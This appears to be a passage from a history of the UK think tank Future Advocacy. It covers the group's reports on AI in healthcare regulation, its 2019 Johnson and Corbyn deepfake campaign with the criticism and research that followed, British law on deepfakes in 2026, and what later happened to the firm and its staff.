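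The Canadian approach leaves a gap for tools that officially only assist but are close to autonomous in practice, as when a tired radiologist almost never overrules one. The radiologist would still be blamed, and a manufacturer could help to keep it that way by wording its statement of intended use cautiously. Fenech and Buston identified this kind of complacency as a safety problem that regulation and medical training had barely addressed, but they didn't connect it to liability.

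### Data and unequal care

Asking each patient for consent works badly when a dataset covers millions of people and nobody can foresee its uses. Fenech and Buston gave the example of an algorithm from Google and its sister company Verily that could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. They wanted the health sector to work out whether broad, opt-out or presumed consent would be acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with Buston's earlier evidence to the Lords, in which he wanted people to consent for a set period and a specific function, because patients cannot specify a function that nobody has foreseen.

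The public may be fairly relaxed about sharing health data under some conditions. Fenech and Buston cited a Wellcome workshop study of 246 patients and health workers, in which 17 per cent opposed giving companies access to their data for research. When asked a question that included the possible benefits, 61 per cent said they would rather share data with companies than miss out on those benefits. More recently, Pharmacy Business reported a UK-wide poll in which 75 per cent were willing to share at least some health data to develop AI for the NHS.

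By 2020, there was evidence that algorithms were contributing to health inequality. Fenech and Buston described one widely used in the United States to estimate how much care patients needed. Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score, and so the same access to services. They expected a less obvious version of the problem in heart imaging. Hospitals in rich countries do most of the newer types of scan, often at specialist centres, so developers have few images of other patients to train their software on.

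### Recommendations and reception

The report's firmest advice was that companies and hospitals developing the tools should start from the real needs of patients and clinicians, and make sure that patients and relatives had a say. Beyond that, Fenech and his colleagues mostly asked for research, and left open, for instance, whether patients should have a right to refuse AI in their care. This was restrained for an organisation whose chief executive usually proposed action for ministers. It was reasonable when so few tools were in use, but it gave the government little to act on.

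The follow-up work was more practical. In September 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care published a code of conduct for data-driven health technology, and developers wanted to know how to comply. NHSX, the government unit then responsible for NHS technology, issued guidance in October 2019. Future Advocacy contributed the advice on transparency, openness and fitting algorithms safely into existing services. It mainly directed developers to existing tools, such as a data ethics worksheet from the Open Data Institute, which is also on Future Advocacy's client list. This is the clearest case of the firm's health work entering official policy.

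Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2018) listed the 2018 report in its policy briefing of 15 May, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare and research*, with others from the Lords committee, the Royal Society and the innovation foundation Nesta. The report was one entry in a box of examples, so the listing shows that specialists knew of it, but not that they relied on it. The Japanese translation suggests closer reading. Yusuke Inoue translated all ten questions and their subdivisions, and his translation is an appendix in the Japanese health ministry's database of research grants. A list of questions is probably easier to use in another country than a set of proposals for the UK government.

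Fenech and Buston's 2020 paper, one of Future Advocacy's last publications, appeared in a special issue on heart imaging. The paper disclosed that Fenech had worked since September 2019 for Ada Health, a company that makes AI health tools.

### British rules in 2026

The 2018 report raised the concern that established health regulators might clash with the new bodies that governments were creating to oversee AI. Two years later, Fenech and Buston reported that this had not happened, because the new bodies had not become involved in health. But they warned that poor communication among the many existing health regulators could leave gaps.

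The complaint was still common years later. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. Many of the 761 responses to its call for evidence described duplication, fragmented oversight and rules written for devices that do not change, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026). HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so this figure does not measure public opinion. However, in a survey that King's Health Partners (2026) reported in May, 76 per cent wanted official approval and regulation of AI tools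 used in patient care, even if this slowed adoption.

The 2018 report also raised the question of what rules would suit algorithms that keep learning after approval. The commission published its answer on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing well in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in service. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, and the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) announced a new round of MHRA trials on monitoring devices after approval.

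Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test after acceptance would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

Fenech and Buston largely got what they wanted when the commission recommended a new expectation that patients will know when AI plays a part in their care. But the commission wants a "proportionate" approach, which could turn out weaker than the strict rule Fenech and Buston had proposed.

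Liability is still the hardest question. Respondents to the call for evidence broadly agreed that responsibility should be shared, but disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm. Some chose the clinician, others the hospital or other provider, and others the manufacturer. One healthcare professional wanted liability to depend on control and reasonable reliance, which is close to the Canadian approach and would deal better with the case of the tired radiologist. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said its recommendations would deliver clear accountability. But the measures the MHRA highlighted at the launch covered approval, monitoring, public information and enforcement, not how to divide liability for errors such as a missed tumour.

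Fenech and his colleagues also asked how using AI to understand one's symptoms would differ from searching online before seeing a doctor, a smaller question in 2018 that is now much more important. King's College London has since surveyed people who ask chatbots for health advice. A quarter said they did so because they were waiting too long for NHS services, and 59 per cent thought it had been good for their physical health. But 21 per cent had decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot told them.

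## The 2019 election deepfakes and the organisation's later work

On 12 November 2019, a month before the general election, Future Advocacy released a deepfake video in which Boris Johnson appeared to ask the country to make Jeremy Corbyn prime minister. In a second deepfake, Corbyn appeared to endorse Johnson. In both videos, the fake politician eventually admitted to being a deepfake.

The scripts imitated each man's style. In the version that City AM's *General Election 2019* (2019) quoted, the fake Johnson said that only Corbyn could "make Britain great again – huzzah!" and compared himself to Odysseus, who told the Cyclops that he was nobody. The fake Corbyn recalled his promise of a kinder, gentler politics and backed Johnson as a man who "works for the many, not the few", a Labour slogan. The fake Corbyn also said, "Don't listen to me – I'm not even sure who I am."

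Areeq Chowdhury, who ran the firm's think tank, made the videos with the artist Bill Posters, already known for a deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg. Bill Posters' press release, *‘Deep Fakes’ of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019), described them as the first deepfakes of candidates released during a live election.

### Making the videos

The project took six months, according to The Big Issue's *Forget fake news*, and the team spent two of them recreating the two politicians' faces from the nose to the chin. The team used a technique called video dialogue replacement. Darren Altman, an impressionist who had appeared on *Britain's Got Talent*, recorded the new words, and the team used technology from the Israeli company Canny AI to alter real footage of each politician so that the lips matched his recording.

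Catrin Nye, a BBC reporter, followed the making of the videos for the Victoria Derbyshire programme, which featured them on the day of their release. The Canary (2019), a left-wing news site, wrote that Nye had "teamed up" with Future Advocacy to produce them. Nye herself wrote only that she had followed the process, and the BBC's *The fake video where Johnson and Corbyn endorse each other* credited the video to Future Advocacy and Posters. The BBC's role was still important because it gave a small firm's stunt a national audience in a campaign that Brexit dominated.

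### What the campaign asked for

Chowdhury complained mainly that politicians had left disinformation to the technology companies. He wanted the parties to work together on new laws covering deepfakes, fake news and micro-targeted political adverts, which use personal data to target small groups of voters. He told Digital Trends (2019) that the problem was a bit like climate change, because everyone had to tackle it together but had not done so.

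Future Advocacy listed four challenges:

- detection: can anyone build a tool that spots a deepfake when someone uploads it, or after it has spread?
- the "liar's dividend": a person caught on genuine footage can dismiss it as a deepfake
- regulation: what limits should apply to making deepfakes, and could anyone enforce them?
- damage limitation: who should deal with the harm when regulation fails?

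The campaign demanded new law but left many questions unanswered, including what the law should prohibit. Future Advocacy said it was using the videos to crowdsource policy ideas, but there is no sign that it published any.

Posters had firmer demands. He wanted the government to stop Facebook and Google from carrying political adverts and to ban micro-targeting completely. He also wanted the parties to act on what a Commons committee and the Information Commissioner had recommended after inquiries into fake news and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters.

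These demands mostly concerned advertising and personal data, not deepfakes. Posters even told Dawson (2019), in *The artist behind the Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn deepfakes*, that deepfakes were "kind of redundant" for politicians, since Facebook already let them target voters with false claims. His argument supports regulating adverts well, but does little to justify spending six months on deepfakes.

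### Did the videos add to the misinformation?

Computer Weekly's *Deepfake it until you make it* accused Future Advocacy of fuelling the threat it wanted to highlight. The Telegraph had posted the Corbyn video under a headline that said he urged voters to back Johnson and mentioned only at the end that this was a deepfake. The clip ranked fifth in a YouTube search for the two men's names. VICE's *Deepfake of Boris Johnson Wants to Warn You About Deepfakes* also said such videos were the last thing an election needed.

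The makers argued that years of warnings had achieved nothing, so they were using "shock and humour", and that the videos revealed they were fake. VICE conceded that Posters had some grounds for this approach, because his Zuckerberg video and the coverage of it had forced Facebook to decide what kinds of satire and misinformation it would allow.

Richard Forno, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Digital Trends that the average person would probably believe the videos. The pictures may have been convincing enough, but the message was so unlikely that few British voters would have believed it for long. The critics didn't identify anyone who had believed it. But someone could have cut off the confession and shared the rest, and the makers couldn't have prevented that.

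The more serious risk was to people's trust in genuine videos. Chowdhury later worked on this problem with three other researchers in a British experiment with about 1,100 people, reported in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023). One group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Another group, given no warning, watched four of those clips and a high-quality deepfake. In the first group, 34.1 per cent noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9 per cent in the second, so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

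The researchers told a third group what deepfakes were and warned that at least one of the five clips was fake. Even with this warning, only 21.6 per cent picked the deepfake and nothing else, while nearly half picked more than one clip. Of those who picked a single clip, roughly two in five chose correctly, about twice the rate expected by chance.

Lewis and colleagues also built a simple model of how a warning can backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 videos are fake, and that a viewer doubts 60 per cent of the fakes and 10 per cent of the genuine ones. The viewer doubts 60 fakes and 990 genuine videos, so about 6 per cent of the doubts are correct. If a warning raises the two rates to 80 and 20 per cent, the viewer correctly doubts 20 more fakes but wrongly doubts another 990 genuine videos, and only about 4 per cent of the doubts are correct.

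Lewis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a general warning about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve the videos shown with it, real or fake. Future Advocacy's stunt was such a warning, so it may have helped the liars the organisation was worried about, although nobody measured its effect.

### Were they really deepfakes?

The Canary objected that these were only "shallowfakes", because an impressionist had supplied the voice. In its view, a deepfake looks and sounds just like the real thing and is impossible to detect. It feared that viewers who laughed at the Corbyn voice would conclude that deepfakes were nothing to worry about.

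The objection to calling the videos deepfakes is weak, because the team used machine learning to make two politicians appear to say things they had not said, which is what the word usually means. Other writers reserved "shallowfake" for ordinary editing, such as the slowed-down video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi sound drunk. A definition that covers only undetectable fakes would also exclude most of the deepfakes then online.

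The worry about complacency is more reasonable, since nearly everyone agreed that the Corbyn voice was poor. It is hard to reconcile with Computer Weekly's complaint, because a video unconvincing enough to reassure someone would be unlikely to mislead them. But the videos could have reassured some viewers and misled others, particularly as Johnson's voice was better than Corbyn's.

### The people deepfakes were already hurting

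On the day of the release, Prospect's *It's not male politicians who edited "deepfake" videos target* (2019) argued that the campaign was distracting from a harm that was already happening. The security company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the previous year's number. Of these, 96 per cent were pornographic, and all of the pornographic ones targeted women. Most of the women were actresses or musicians, because making a convincing fake still took a lot of footage. But someone had already made one of Noelle Martin, an Australian law student with no public profile.

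Martin Moore, who had written a book on digital threats to elections, told Prospect that deepfakes were still some way from becoming a real problem for elections. He thought crudely edited footage was the more pressing concern.

The makers largely agreed with this criticism. Posters told Dawson that the abuse of women's bodies, identity and privacy was "what we really need to be focussing on". Chowdhury told The Big Issue that pornographic deepfakes earned their creators money, which encouraged them to make more, and suggested compensating victims. Compensation was one of his more practical ideas, but it came three weeks after the launch. The four challenges did not mention women or pornography. A video of two party leaders was probably bound to attract more coverage, but Future Advocacy could have used that attention to raise the issue.

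### How long did the impressionist last?

Chowdhury said the work had given him "a bit of hope" because it took so long. He thought the real danger would come when forgers no longer needed a human to do the voice, which he expected to be "at least a few years" away.

He was about right. In 2023 a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, spread on X, formerly Twitter. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, X refused to remove the clip because it said it could not prove the recording was fake. The case is therefore imperfect evidence about voice cloning, but a very good example of how hard fakes are to detect. *Deepfake Defences*, a paper from the communications regulator Ofcom, cites further cases from the same period, including one involving the London mayor, Sadiq Khan, and a fraud in Hong Kong that used a fake finance chief.

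Chowdhury had treated the voice as the last obstacle to a convincing video, but once forgers could imitate a voice well, they often didn't need video. The Starmer clip was only audio, so it had no badly matched lips to show that it was fake.

Many forgers also wanted money rather than votes. While Rishi Sunak was prime minister, fraudsters ran adverts in which a fake BBC newsreader described a project that had supposedly made Sunak rich, according to Fenimore Harper's *Deep Faked Political Ads*. They used his apparent endorsement to cheat people out of their savings.

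Meta, Google, X and Microsoft later signed an accord promising to deal with deceptive AI in elections themselves. Chowdhury had complained in 2019 about leaving the problem to technology companies.

### British law in late 2026

Parliament has since done far more about sexual deepfakes than political ones. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create or request an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie (2026) explained to members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, who were considering their own law, that only magistrates' courts can try these offences. The Scottish government had recently consulted on similar offences.

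England and Wales also have new offences covering "nudification" tools, software that produces fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published that October, gives police guidance on the offences.

Future Advocacy had questioned whether anyone could enforce limits on deepfakes, and the early signs are discouraging. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports on investigations into images people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Anonymous accounts, the need to get data from platforms, and national borders can all hinder prosecution.

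None of these offences would cover a fake video of a prime minister endorsing his opponent. The Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits certain false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but a fake endorsement does not fit that description well. By the time of the 2019 stunt, California and Texas had passed laws against damaging deepfakes of candidates near an election. Experts told VICE that such laws could stifle free speech, and a carelessly written law might well have banned Future Advocacy's own videos.

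ControlAI, a later group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, took on the same problem with its *Campaign against Deepfakes*. It drafted British and American bills and says 64 UK legislators back its goal of banning deepfakes "across the supply chain", which would put duties on companies that make or host the tools as well as on the people who use them. The bills are not law, but they gave legislators a text to support or oppose, which Future Advocacy had not done.

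Technical work on detection has moved towards labelling. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) examined watermarks, records of where a file came from, AI labels and notes that add context. These measures reduce the need for viewers to spot fakes by eye, but viewers still have to trust whoever applies the label, as Lewis and colleagues pointed out about warnings.

### Future Advocacy after 2020

Future Advocacy's last known publications on AI policy are the automation briefing of February 2020 and the heart-imaging paper of that April. No public record explains why the publications stopped. The company carried on as a consultancy with Buston in charge.

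Future Advocacy has since grown well beyond its old size. The German Bundestag's lobbying register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) listed it as active on 29 June 2026, with Buston as chief executive. The register recorded a Gates Foundation grant of about €3.3 million for 2024, and the foundation gave it about €3.4 million in 2025. The money is for persuading Germans that development aid also serves their country's strategic interests, for example by improving security and preventing pandemics. In its entry, Future Advocacy says it emails, phones and meets decision-makers but does no lobbying, by which it seems to mean that it doesn't work on particular laws.

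This took Buston back to the subject he had campaigned on before AI. In an advert for a job starting in January 2026, Future Advocacy described a Gates-funded "lab" that would try to change how people in the European Union talk about aid, and listed its offices as London, Brussels and Berlin. By the following spring, it was advertising for an *HR and Finance Coordinator* to help run a "growing organisation".

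AI is now a smaller part of the business. The 2025 advert offered clients training in the ethical use of AI for campaigning, and DevelopmentAid's *Future Advocacy*, a directory entry from January 2026, still calls the firm a "consultancy and think tank". On a ticketing page, Future Advocacy says it "broke the internet" with the deepfakes.

Chowdhury later became head of policy for data and digital technologies at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. His profile on the website of the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, *Areeq Chowdhury*, describes the deepfakes as his most notable project. He was a Labour councillor in the London borough of Newham from 2022 to 2026. According to the Open Data Institute's *Areeq Chowdhury*, he is now a senior policy consultant at the institute, which is a former research client of Future Advocacy.

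Fenech had left for Ada Health two months before the videos came out. In 2021 he co-founded Una Health, where he is chief medical officer. According to the medical-software consultancy OpenRegulatory, German public health insurance pays for Una's app, which takes readings from patients' glucose monitors and recommends changes to diet and exercise. Fenech had wanted software to take over similar work in his NHS clinic.
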